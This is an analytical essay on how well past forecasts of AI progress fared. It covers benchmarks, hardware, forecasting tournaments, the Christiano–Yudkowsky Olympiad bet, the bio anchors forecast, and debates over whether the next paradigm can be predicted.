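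Earlier, though, benchmarks had worked against neural networks. Some of Gururaja and colleagues' interviewees criticised the lack of funding for ideas that did not score well immediately, which contributed to the neglect of neural networks until 2011. *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) notes that support vector machines looked stronger on the tests of the late 1990s and early 2000s, and that researchers had tried neural translation by 1997, long before it could beat statistical systems. Benchmarks favour methods that work with the data and computers of the day, so they can hold back a method that needs more of both, then speed up its adoption once these are available.

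### The monoculture claim

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks eventually narrowed the field to a monoculture of ever-larger deep networks. They estimated publication rates for several methods at 14 leading venues from 1993 to 2018. Deep learning took off in 2013, while the number of papers on the other methods stayed roughly constant. They write that these rivals "effectively faded away", but only the rivals' share of papers fell, as the field grew.

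They give several reasons for the narrowing. If a paper needs a record score to get published, the safest plan is to make a small change to the current best method. Large technology companies had the data and chips to make networks bigger, and they preferred that predictable gain to a risky search for new ideas. Researchers also changed how they reported results. They used to plot accuracy against the number of training examples, which showed the strengths of methods that learned from little data, but later they mostly used tables of accuracy alone.

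*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, the newer version of the paper, argues that benchmarks and large networks reinforced each other. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, which large networks excelled at. The networks were also so hard to interpret that reviewers struggled to judge them in any other way, so the field relied on benchmarks even more. The 2024 version emphasizes how benchmarks prepared the field for the change. Mutual influence is a better explanation, because contests had existed for 25 years before one method took over.

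Whether the field is a monoculture depends on how finely one divides it. Koch and Peterson see essentially no major innovation in network design between 2017 and 2021, but pretraining took over language research in those years, so how people trained models changed greatly even while their choice of models was narrow.

### The case for benchmarks

Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems accepts most criticisms of benchmarks but argues that benchmarks worked better than anyone had reason to expect. Networks ranked in the same order on Recht and colleagues' new ImageNet pictures, and Hardt reports that rankings usually hold on other data sets too. For example, networks that do better on the tiny pictures of CIFAR-10 also tend to do better on ImageNet. For a stricter test, researchers built ImageNot, a collection of noisy web data that matches ImageNet in size but otherwise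 differs as much as possible. They trained the main designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch and got the same ranking.

The ranking of those networks therefore did not depend on ImageNet's particular pictures. *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) cites contrary evidence that the winner often depends on the choice of test, and that changing a program's random starting numbers can change its score by more than a reported gain. Both findings can be right, since a large gap between two methods is more likely than a small one to persist when the test changes. ImageNot also compared only designs that people had already developed, so it could not show how well a neglected method might have performed with more development.

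Hardt is less confident about language models. Some were trained on more material resembling the test than others, so a worse model can rank higher. Many benchmarks also combine scores from different tasks into one ranking, and adding a weak model to the comparison can change the order of the top models.

Benchmarks may also affect what researchers expect. Campolo (2025), in *State-of-the-Art*, argues that they encourage extrapolation, the assumption that the present pattern of improvement will continue. When scores get near the maximum, researchers design a harder test and scores start rising again, so progress looks like a steady series of records. Rapid feedback strengthens the habit, and Campolo quotes the linguist Mark Liberman, who called the cycle of training and testing "addictive". If Campolo is right, researchers should be better at predicting the next score than a change of method.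 But Campolo offers the argument as a hypothesis and did not measure anyone's expectations.

### Hardware and the paths not taken

Hooker argues in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Hooker's main example of a losing idea is neural networks. Researchers had backpropagation and convolutional networks by the 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to the many simultaneous multiplications that deep networks need. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics processors.

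Hooker worries that the chips that made neural networks succeed now make alternatives harder to try. Capsule networks, for example, were meant to handle rotated objects better than convolutional networks do. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips specialised for standard neural-network calculations. A new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so manufacturers design for methods that customers already use. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about text diffusion, a possible alternative to today's Transformers.

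Luck explains only part of this, because researchers also adapt their methods to hardware. The Transformer's designers, for example, chose a structure that suited graphics processors. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, which would also give manufacturers a reason to build them. A forecaster can measure in advance how well a method fits the next generation of chips, but this won't identify which method will succeed, since many may fit the same chip.

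The publication data, careers and interviews together suggest that researchers switch to a method when it clearly beats others on a test they trust, especially if it is easy to copy and journals, conferences and employers reward them for using it. Shared software adds to the effect. Some of Gururaja and colleagues' interviewees said that people increasingly choose methods that are easy to implement with the standard tools.

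This evidence does not show that another approach would have failed. Hooker concedes that it is hard to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, and the other studies have the same problem. After 2013, deep learning attracted most of the money, chips and new researchers. Support vector machines might have stagnated because they had reached their limits or because few people were still trying to improve them, and the publication data would look much the same either way. Interviews cannot settle the question, because the people interviewed already know which method won. Examples of neglected ideas that later succeeded cannot settle it either, because they leave out ideas that would have worked but that nobody revived.

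A better test would give a neglected method the same resources as the winner. Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of LSTMs with Transformers did this on a small scale, though without equal tuning. A fair test of capsule networks might also require a different chip.

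## Forecasts made in advance and how they turned out

In 2007 Feng-Hsiung Hsu, chief engineer of the chess computer Deep Blue, predicted that a program could reach world-champion level at Go within ten years. He was right about the timing, since AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol nine years later. But he expected the program to win as Deep Blue had, mostly by searching enormous numbers of moves, and according to Google's *AlphaGo* (2016), brute force could not have worked in Go. Predicting when a program will reach a given score is a different skill from predicting which method it will use, and people have been much more willing to give dates and numbers when predicting scores than when predicting methods.

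### Go

None of the best-known Go forecasts came with a probability.

| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | July 1997 | Perhaps "a hundred years" or longer | 19 years |
| Hsu | 2007 | Within ten years, by brute force | 9 years |
| Hiroshi Yamashita | 2011 | Superhuman play in four years | 5 years |
| Rémi Coulom | 2014 | "Maybe ten years" | 2 years |
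| Michael Bowling | January 2015 | Five years at most | 14 months |

Wei's *Notch one more for computers* quotes the 1997 forecast. Brundage reports forecasts by Yamashita, who extrapolated the trend in Go programs' strength, and by Bowling, who had built a program that essentially solved a form of poker. Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, told an interviewer that he did not like to make predictions.

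Yamashita's method was better than Coulom's intuition, but some luck was involved. Progress slowed after 2011, and Brundage thinks that repeating the calculation a year before AlphaGo would probably have given a later date. The size of the error also depends on which match counts, and Yamashita was two years out if it is AlphaGo's May 2017 win over Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player (Wikipedia, *Computer Go*). The extrapolation also did not indicate that neural networks would close the gap.

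Google wrote in January 2016 that experts had expected it to take at least another ten years for a computer to beat a top Go professional. Brundage objects that nobody had surveyed experts properly and that people who quoted Coulom left out optimists such as Bowling. Some specialists still doubted AlphaGo after it had beaten the European champion. Scientific American reported that the game programmers Jonathan Schaeffer and David Fotland both expected Lee Sedol to beat it in March.

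### Surveys of researchers

In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and colleagues asked 352 machine learning researchers when machines would do various things better or more cheaply than people. The combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task within 45 years. When the question was about automating every job, the combined answers put the 50% point about 120 years away. The two events are nearly the same, so the forecasts depended heavily on the wording of the question.

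Researchers expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, and chatbots could do so by about 2023. In the 2022 survey, researchers gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2060. A year later, after ChatGPT had appeared, a larger survey of 2,778 researchers put that date at 2047. This 13-year shift in one year suggests that researchers were reacting to progress more than anticipating it. The headline questions asked for dates, so the answers can't show whether researchers foresaw the methods.

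### Forecasts of mathematics and knowledge tests

In August 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid for forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks. Between 60 and 70 people on the platform Hypermind competed for $5,000 per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Best score when forecast | Forecast for 30 June 2022 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
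| MMLU (exam questions) | 44% | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | – | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with deliberately misleading images | – | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The forecasters had not expected a score of about 50% on MATH until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that would be surprisingly fast progress.

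However, the size of the MATH error depended heavily on timing. Google released Minerva, the model that scored 50.3%, on the day the forecasts came due. If it had released the model a day later, the record would still have been about 7% on the due date, and the same forecast would have looked too optimistic. Forecasts of a jump like this are hard to score fairly with one fixed date.

"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" (2021) also forecast that substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as scale, because accuracy was rising so slowly with model size. This was partly right. Minerva was a very large language model, but it also had extra training on mathematical text, wrote out its working, and gave the most common answer from many attempts.

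In July 2022, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts and his reasons for them, and a year later he scored both. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the best MATH score rose to 69.6%, slightly below the middle of his predicted range, and that the MMLU result was somewhat above the middle. He had correctly named larger general models as the main source of progress on MMLU. On MATH, he had identified most of the sources of improvement but forgotten that larger models would also train on more data. The Hypermind forecasters missed on MMLU again. Steinhardt had warned that their median of 72.5% was too low, because combining two existing advances should give 74.2%.

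A 2022 tournament was a larger test, with 169 specialists and "superforecasters", people with strong records of forecasting on general questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25% |
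| QuALITY score reached (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so they did not underestimate all change. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. Across the 38 questions whose outcomes were known, individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a formula that extended the existing trend. Many of those questions concerned slow-moving quantities, though, and a trend line starting at 7% would have predicted MATH scores poorly.

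### The Olympiad bet

In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who disagree about how suddenly AI will advance, looked for a near-term question on which their expectations differed. Christiano wanted a bet because each of them could read past events as support for his own view. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, which sets six problems for the world's best high-school students.

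Christiano first put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by the end of 2025 below 4%, while Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Christiano doubled his figure after looking at old problems and medal thresholds. In the final terms, set out in Christiano (2022), *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky 16%, that an AI built before one of the 2022 to 2025 contests could win gold at that contest. Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI could solve the hardest problem.

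In July 2025, experimental language models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, just enough for gold, and Christiano conceded. His doubts about the hardest problems held up better, since no system solved the sixth.

Even this carefully worded bet needed clarifying. Early in the exchange, both men had spoken of the end of 2025 as the deadline. On the betting market's page, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano explained that the final terms required a system built before the contest. A model finished in autumn 2025 would have met the original deadline but missed the final one.

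Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold a probability of 16%, and Christiano had given it 8%, so the win is two-to-one evidence in Yudkowsky's favour, or one bit. Someone who had trusted the two equally should now give Yudkowsky a weight of 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08), or 67%. If no AI had won gold, the weight on Christiano would have risen only to 0.92 / (0.92 + 0.84), or 52%, because both had expected that result.

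Christiano also wrote in advance how losing the bet would change his other views. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a very abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%. Each change roughly doubles the odds, which matches the size of the bet.

There are good reasons to shift one's view less than that. One commenter objected that two to one was far too strong when neither man had spent much time on the question, and suggested something nearer 1.05 to one. Christiano largely agreed. The same models might also have missed gold on a more usual set of problems. The five they solved all rated 25 or less on a difficulty scale that runs to 50, and Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) notes that only one other contest since 2000 had so many problems at that level.

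Epoch AI concludes that the result revealed little about progress, since earlier models could already solve problems of this difficulty. That gave people little reason to change their views in July 2025. But the result still counts against a low probability given in 2021, because the forecasters had also failed to expect those earlier models. It is stronger evidence against the superforecasters than against Christiano, since Yudkowsky's 16% is about seven times their 2.3%.

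The discussion of methods in 2022 was mostly about programs that search for proofs a computer can check, with special solvers for geometry and algebra. The gold-level models from Google and OpenAI instead wrote their proofs in ordinary language.

### The biological anchors forecast

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, tried to forecast when human-level AI would arrive. Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system, using anchors such as the computing done by a human brain or by all of evolution. Cotra then estimated how fast "effective compute", the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, would grow. The middle of the resulting range was in the early 2050s.

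In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) compares the inputs to Cotra's forecast with later data. Cotra was close on spending and on the falling price of chips, so the forecast largely anticipated the data-centre boom. But Cotra expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, while Epoch AI's figure is 200%, or threefold. Overall, Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold.

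The middle anchors implied that human-level AI would take about a trillion times as much training compute as GPT-3. A simple calculation that assumes constant growth shows how much each error matters.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Years for twelve factors of ten | Date, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 3.6-fold | 21.6 | 2041 |
| Only algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3-fold | 13.1 | 2033 |
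| All inputs corrected | 10.7-fold | 11.7 | 2031 |

The full model gives later dates, partly because it assumes that growth in spending can slow. Correcting its estimate of algorithmic progress still removes most of the error. Cotra had written that she had researched this part of the model least. She based the estimate mainly on one study, Hernandez and Brown's work on AlexNet, and then reduced the study's figure. Matching AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target by 2019, and efficiency has improved faster on harder targets.

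The model also used single values for such inputs instead of ranges, which made it overconfident. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. Some readers suspect a different cause, that the inputs would have been adjusted to produce a respectable-sounding answer. Alexander doubts this, because only one suitable study of algorithmic progress existed at the time.

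The forecast's growth rate was clearly wrong, though the threefold figure in this post-mortem is disputed. Human-level AI has not arrived, so Alexander's verdict that the forecast was twenty years late is based on newer forecasts rather than an actual outcome.

Cotra's shorter-range forecasts have done better. In January 2026 she predicted that by the end of the year the best score on Epoch's capabilities index would rise from 154 to 169 and METR's time horizon would reach 24 hours. By November the figures were 174 and up to 27 hours, although both organisations had changed their measurements in the meantime.

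### Forecasts of method

Yann LeCun made the most famous correct forecast about methods in December 2016. In a conference talk, he compared intelligence to a cake in which unsupervised learning was the bulk, supervised learning was the icing and reinforcement learning was the cherry. He gave unsupervised learning the largest share because predicting data gives a network far more information to learn from than labels or rewards do. He later replaced "unsupervised" with "self-supervised", the usual term for learning to predict parts of the data from other parts.

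Less than two years later, GPT and BERT made self-supervised pretraining dominant in language research, and the later addition of reinforcement learning is also consistent with LeCun's image. He deserves credit for naming the training signal when supervised learning and self-play were getting most of the attention. But his talk concentrated on predicting video, and the success came from text. He also gave no date or probability, so no result by a given year could have counted against the image.

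In 2020, soon after GPT-3 appeared, the independent writer Gwern Branwen proposed the scaling hypothesis. It holds that once researchers have a network design that scales, training larger versions on more data will produce increasingly general abilities. Most researchers at the time disagreed with this forecast that the existing method would keep working. Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern found that performance was still improving with scale along the same trend and made a new list of predictions. Gwern graded some of them in 2025.

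| Prediction in 2022 for the next two years | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models | Wrong within months, when ChatGPT appeared. Gwern's "most important wrong prediction" |
| Video generation would be the next field to fall | Right |
| The largest image models would resist misleading images without special methods | Not shown by 2025 |
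| DeepMind would scale up Gato, one network for many kinds of task | No successor by 2024, because DeepMind turned to a rival for ChatGPT |
| Perhaps mathematics would advance suddenly, through models that write code, reason in words and search | Broadly right, with silver-level Olympiad results in July 2024 |
| At least one shift that nobody expected | Gwern later assigned this to ChatGPT's popularity |

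The suggestion about mathematics was unusual in including most of the components of later systems, though it was tentative and began with "perhaps". The last prediction would have been easy to get right.

In March 2025 Thane Ruthenis predicted in *A Bear Case* that reinforcement learning on language models would "not meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification". Ruthenis gave the overall picture an 80% probability in the comment thread *Oh no, OpenAI hasn’t been meaningfully advancing the frontier*.

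The Olympiad results came four months later and are evidence against the claim about reinforcement learning. The models wrote five proofs in ordinary language without a logical gap, although no program can automatically check such proofs. In November 2026, METR also found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, though they remained weak at some of them. The claim was too strong, but it may hold for some kinds of work, and the word "meaningfully" is vague enough that both sides can still argue their case.

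The bear case was too optimistic about AI's performance on FrontierMath. Ruthenis mostly expected models to beat the benchmark by the end of 2025, but allowed that it might take years. At the end of 2025, the best score on the original problems was only about 40%. Models beat a harder tier, added after the forecast, in September 2026.

Ruthenis also expected that longer reasoning would not lead to "math being solved", and wrote that the other predictions might fail if it did. The post does not define "solved", but in November 2026 Douglas, Gross and colleagues accepted an AI proof of half of a Millennium Prize problem ("Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory"), so the exception may now apply. The central forecast, that human-level AI will need a different approach, probably found in the 2030s, is still unresolved.

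The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had similar doubts in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, which argues that training on checkable outcomes would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job as people do. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, largely because of its progress in mathematics. His change of mind does not yet settle who was right.

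### Who gets remembered

Suppose 200 researchers each back one of 20 possible approaches, with ten people behind each. Whichever approach wins, ten researchers will have been right, even if nobody had any foresight. Telling skill from luck requires a list of everything a person predicted, including the misses, and most famous predictions come without one. A fair tally for the field would also include the suggestion, published with the 2019 count of arXiv abstracts, that the deep learning era might soon end.

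People may also misremember what they expected. Gwern recalls that the usual reaction to GPT-3 in May 2020 was disappointment at modest gains from a model a hundred times larger than GPT-2. Within six months, by the same account, researchers were saying that they had expected the result and that anyone could have extrapolated it.

Bets and tournaments avoid this by fixing the wording and recording every answer, but they need a question that somebody can write down in advance. That is easy for a score on MATH, but a question about a method can't be written until somebody has thought of the method. Gwern points out that nobody expected diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise, to take over image generation after June 2020, and says he had not seen anyone even try to explain afterwards why people should have expected it.

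## Arguments over whether the next paradigm can be predicted

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky made their Olympiad bet because they disagreed more broadly about how AI improves. In written debates in late 2021, they argued over whether it improves mostly by small steps that a forecaster can extrapolate, or whether occasional large ideas break the trend.

### The gradualist case and Yudkowsky's reply

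Christiano argued that when thousands of researchers try to improve the same thing, they soon find the easy large gains, and each later idea adds only a little. A new method also usually starts out worse than the one it will replace, and in a large field people notice it and invest in it before it catches up. Forecasters can then track the progress of both methods and estimate when the new one will overtake the old. Christiano thought solar power, digital computers and deep learning had all developed this way.

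Carl Shulman, who largely took Christiano's side, argued that with so many contributors, the effects of separate ideas roughly average out, and he thought past computer science fitted this pattern. He considered a huge leap without weaker predecessors possible but unlikely. He acknowledged that progress in a field is sometimes unusually easy for a while, as when neural networks moved to graphics processors.

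Yudkowsky replied with the example of the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which flew when earlier machines had not. He argued that people can always fit a smooth line to events in hindsight, because by then they know which quantity to plot. A historian can therefore place the aeroplane in a smooth story about transport, but people at the time could not have used that story to predict it. Ajeya Cotra, who also took part, answered for Christiano that gradualists expect smoothness only in quantities that many people are working to improve. In 1903 these included cost per mile travelled but not height flown.

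The two men tested this on Go. DeepMind's 2017 program was about 3,200 Elo points above the best program of 2012, and Christiano put the earlier rate of progress at about 200 points a year. That makes 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead of the trend. He subtracted at least two years for extra hardware and something for inflated ratings, and estimated the lead at roughly ten years. Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen the measure afterwards to make the jump look small, but Christiano's trend line came from a 2014 chart. A forecast based on that chart would therefore have put the 2017 program's strength about a decade too late. Christiano explained that few people had worked on Go before DeepMind did. This is a fair defence, because a forecaster can count the people in a field beforehand.

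One reader objected that the count depends on how the field is defined. Powered flight had few researchers in 1903, but flight in general, including balloons and airships, had many. The same reader suggested that a new idea often changes the slope of a trend more than its level, because the first version is only slightly better than its rivals. Reasoning models fit this description. They began only about nine months ahead of the old trend on Epoch AI's capabilities index but then improved more than twice as fast. Extrapolation can work well for years before and after such a change in slope, but still fail when the earlier trend is used to predict the later one.

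Christiano also said he would be surprised if, within a few years, a clever idea that took little work to find helped as much as spending four times as much on computing. He conceded that the Transformer had done so in translation and that this counted against his view. The first reasoning models may have done so too, since Epoch AI's central estimate is that their gain was equivalent to a tenfold increase in computing. But longer answers contributed about as much as the training did, so training alone was worth about 3.2-fold, just under Christiano's fourfold threshold. The range of estimates is too wide to show whether the training passed it.

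The debaters had trouble finding further tests because both would extrapolate the same trends over the next year or two. One candidate was the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that AI would prove it before the world economy was growing by a sustained 7% a year. An AI-assisted proof appeared in November 2026, before any such growth. Yudkowsky had said that this order of events would fit his picture of the future better than Christiano's. However, he had roughly estimated the chance of a machine proof before AI ended the world at 40% to 65%, so the result favours him by two to one at most.

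### Whether recurrent networks would have stalled

Gwern used the Transformer to argue against gradualism. Without it, Gwern argued, OpenAI would have spent $10 million on a recurrent version of GPT-3, seen little improvement, and given up. Researchers would have kept using recurrent networks with fewer than 100 million weights, and language modelling would have become a mature technology, improving slowly. Gwern's evidence was that LSTMs gained less than Transformers from added size, which Gundlach and colleagues later confirmed on small models.

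Christiano answered that nobody can observe what would have happened "by simply looking." By 2017, many researchers were already combining attention with LSTMs. Gwern's result would require either that attention never caught on or that everyone used it between two sentences without anyone thinking to use it within one, and Christiano found both hard to believe.

Later accounts mostly support him. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reports AI researcher Sholto Douglas's view that someone could have invented the Transformer two years earlier. Many people had already seen that attention could carry information across long passages and make training more parallel. *You Could've Invented Transformers*, on Gwern's own website, proposes a tutorial that would derive the design in logical steps from simple models of word sequences. Such a tutorial would show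 that the design could be reached this way, but its writer would already know the result.

Jack Morris, in the essay reprinted by Freethink, gives another reason to think the Transformer was replaceable. Researchers spent about a year adjusting a state-space model, a different kind of network, until it performed about as well as a BERT-style Transformer trained on the same data, though they knew what score to aim for. Gwern similarly pointed out that the designers of networks without attention, which had a small revival around 2021, had mostly started from a modern Transformer and removed parts.

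A delay of a few years therefore seems much more likely than a permanent stall. This gives a forecaster limited help, because the ingredients were public in 2015 but so were those of many designs that failed, and nobody had yet measured how much more this one would gain from scale.

### Rules drawn from past shifts

Other writers try to predict the next change from what earlier changes had in common. In *Machine Learning Eras and their Bottlenecks*, Tea Pearce argues that a new era begins when researchers avoid the old obstacle altogether. When features were designed by hand, most researchers tried to design better ones, but the field advanced when networks learned their own. Later, many researchers looked for ways to make better use of scarce labels, but progress came from training models to predict text, which requires no labels.

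Morris's rule is that each breakthrough opens a new source of data. Richard Sutton proposed a third rule in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", that general methods which can use ever more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of the task.

All three rules came after most of the events they explain. The table shows what someone who knew the rules could reasonably have concluded at earlier dates.

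| Rule | 2013 | Early 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the bottleneck (Pearce) | Labels are scarce, so learn without them | The same, by self-play or by predicting text or video | Each task still needs labels for fine-tuning, so avoid fine-tuning |
| Open a new data source (Morris) | Translated documents, web text, speech or video | Web text, video, games or robots | Captioned pictures, video or robots |
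| Use more computing (Sutton) | Replace hand-built systems with large networks | Extend self-play and search, after AlphaGo | Train much larger language models |
| What came next | Translation networks (2014) | Pretraining on text (2018) | GPT-3 and prompting (2020), then training on human ratings (2022) |

Pearce's rule gives the right direction in 2016 and 2019. In 2013 it is too early, because the next advance still used labels, in the form of existing human translations. It also would not have helped anyone in 2016 choose text over self-play. Morris's rule gives a list of possible answers. In 2013 and 2016 the list includes the right one along with several others, and it includes video every time. A forecaster using the rule in 2019 would probably have missed human ratings, because they did not look much like a large new source of data.

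Sutton's rule works best in 2019, when a forecaster using it would have predicted GPT-3. In early 2016, the same forecaster would have chosen self-play, which was then using record amounts of computing, and missed the first pretrained Transformers, which used a tiny fraction of the computing of the largest runs. The rule also wouldn't have helped predict InstructGPT, whose improvement came from people's judgements and took little extra computing. The rule may still be right over decades, but it isn't enough to forecast the next three years.

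Pearce expects the next era to drop the separate stages of pretraining and alignment and to rely less directly on people, perhaps by learning from interaction instead of demonstrations, but calls it risky to extrapolate from three cases. In 2026 developers still train in stages, though reinforcement learning with automatic checkers fits the predicted decline in human input.

Around April 2025, Morris expected developers to spend 2025 and 2026 collecting everything a program could check, which described the following year well. Morris suggested that the next shift might come from video, since people upload about 500 hours of it to YouTube every minute, or from robot data. Neither had displaced text-based models by late 2026. LeCun had also looked to video in his 2016 talk, so the size of an unused data source is a poor guide to when it will matter.

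### An estimate from age

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates when the next paradigm will come, but not what it will be. He uses Lindy's Law, which assumes that something that has lasted t years will probably last about t more.

The formula follows from one assumption, that people today are looking at a paradigm at a random point in its reign. Let T be the length of the whole reign, so that t/T is the share already past, and suppose this share is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. A successor arrives within s years if T is less than t + s, which means that the share already past is more than t/(t + s). The chance is therefore

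1 − t/(t + s) = s/(t + s)

The Transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the chance of an equally important successor is 25% (3/12) within three years and 50% (9/18) within nine. The table shows the same calculation for other discoveries on Alexander's list.

| Latest discovery of the same importance | Age in 2026 | Chance within 3 years | Years until 25% | Years until 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
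| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 16% | 5.3 | 16 |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 25% | 3 | 9 |
| Human feedback and chatbots (2022) | 4 | 43% | 1.3 | 4 |
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 | 60% | 0.7 | 2 |

Counting reasoning models as a paradigm brings the halfway date forward from 2035 to 2028. There is a good case for counting them, since they combined a new training signal with a new source of data. In an interview with Patel (2025), Sholto Douglas called the success of reinforcement learning on language models the biggest change of the past year. But the last row estimates the wait for another change of that size, and sceptics of language models may have a much larger one in mind.

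The answer also depends on the starting date chosen. One online commenter parodied the argument by saying that AI research began in 1956 and took 61 years to produce the Transformer, so the next insight of that importance should take about another 61.

The assumption that people ask about the next paradigm at a random moment is also doubtful. They ask when they suspect that the current one is failing, or when a lot of money is going into the search. Alexander considers the second possibility and concludes that the estimate is more likely to put the next paradigm too late than too early. Good ideas get harder to find, but the number of researchers has grown enormously, and AI systems are beginning to help them.

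Alexander mainly argues against the view that human-level AI is safely far away because it needs a new paradigm. Even a rough 25% chance of one within three years is a strong argument against that view. The delay between discovery and use may also be shorter next time, because the five years from the Transformer to ChatGPT went mostly into building larger systems, which companies now have. If language models stop improving, Alexander expects a few months of confusion while laboratories try ideas they already have, and then progress at the old rate.

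This last step is much weaker than the calculation before it, because it depends on a suitable idea already being available and on small experiments identifying it. The Transformer's advantage over LSTMs grew with scale, so a few months of small trials could easily lead researchers to choose the wrong candidate.

### The sceptics and their critics

Narayanan and Kapoor (2022), in *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, reject this sort of extrapolation. They argue that neural network researchers spent decades hearing that their methods could not work, then proved the critics wrong, and so learned to dismiss criticism in general. But the obstacle in the 1980s was technical, a shortage of data and computing power, whereas many later obstacles are inherent in the problem being solved. One team building a system for car loans struggled even to define what the system should predict,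 and deep learning hardly beats simple statistical formulas at forecasting people's lives.

They make the same complaint about Sutton's lesson. Its examples include chess and Go, where right and wrong answers are easy to tell apart, and the lesson may not hold where people disagree about the goal. They also stress that a system can score well on a benchmark without being reliable enough for a product, since a single failure in medicine or driving can be catastrophic.

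A reader replied that language is not a narrow, well-defined subject like chess. If that is right, the later success of language models matters more than the sceptics' argument implies. In 2022 the sceptics wrote that discussion of human-level AI, including claims that it was close, had lost touch with reality. AI has since advanced much faster than their tone suggested. Their narrower claim has held up better, because progress has been fastest where a program can check the answer.

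A year earlier, Christiano had replied more generally that many people confidently announce that a trend is about to break, usually without much argument. He did expect GPT-3's trend to end if developers never changed the data, because the unpredictability of text sets a limit. A sceptic who names such a limit gives forecasters something to measure. But the fact that past success does not guarantee future success applies equally to every forecast, including the forecast that a new paradigm will be necessary.

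### Views in late 2025 and 2026

Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators, said in a November 2025 interview that the field had been in an age of scaling from about 2020 to 2025 and was returning to an age of research. He thought that models still generalised far worse than people, and that making them a hundred times larger would not by itself transform them.

Yann LeCun goes further and considers large language models the wrong approach. According to Alexander, LeCun thinks the first human-level systems may still use deep learning, while the psychologist Gary Marcus expects them to combine it with something else, which would be a larger change. Alexander's method gives a 25% chance that the change LeCun expects will happen within three years, and the same chance that the one Marcus expects will happen within about five.

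Companies are paying researchers to look for a successor to the Transformer. Huxiu's *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026) reports that Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the Transformer, left Google in June 2026 to lead research on network design at OpenAI. Less than two years earlier, Google had paid about $2.7 billion in a deal that brought him back. The article describes growing agreement that the next generation of models cannot simply be a larger Transformer. The main reason it gives is that a Transformer has no continually updated memory, so working through a long problem resembles searching old notes. The hiring shows that OpenAI considers the search worthwhile, but it is not evidence that OpenAI has found a successor.

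Dwarkesh Patel makes a different argument. Earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, was at least most of a decade away, but in November he said he expected it by 2030 because he had changed his view of who will do the research. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in autumn 2026, he writes, one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel concedes that AI has progressed most on well-defined problems and that there is little sign of it inventing new fields of mathematics. But he argues that AI companies need training methods that measurably work, and that deep learning has advanced for 15 years without much new theory. He thinks persistently searching for and combining known ideas may be enough, and gives the Transformer as an example.

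In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still argues that current models are less productive at work because they lack some abilities to learn, and he rejects the idea that GPT-6 could automate all office jobs. On this view a new paradigm may well be necessary, and AI may find it. The claim that AI may find it is plausible for improvements that a company can test cheaply, but weaker for ideas whose value appears only at great scale, because even a tireless researcher has to wait for expensive experiments.

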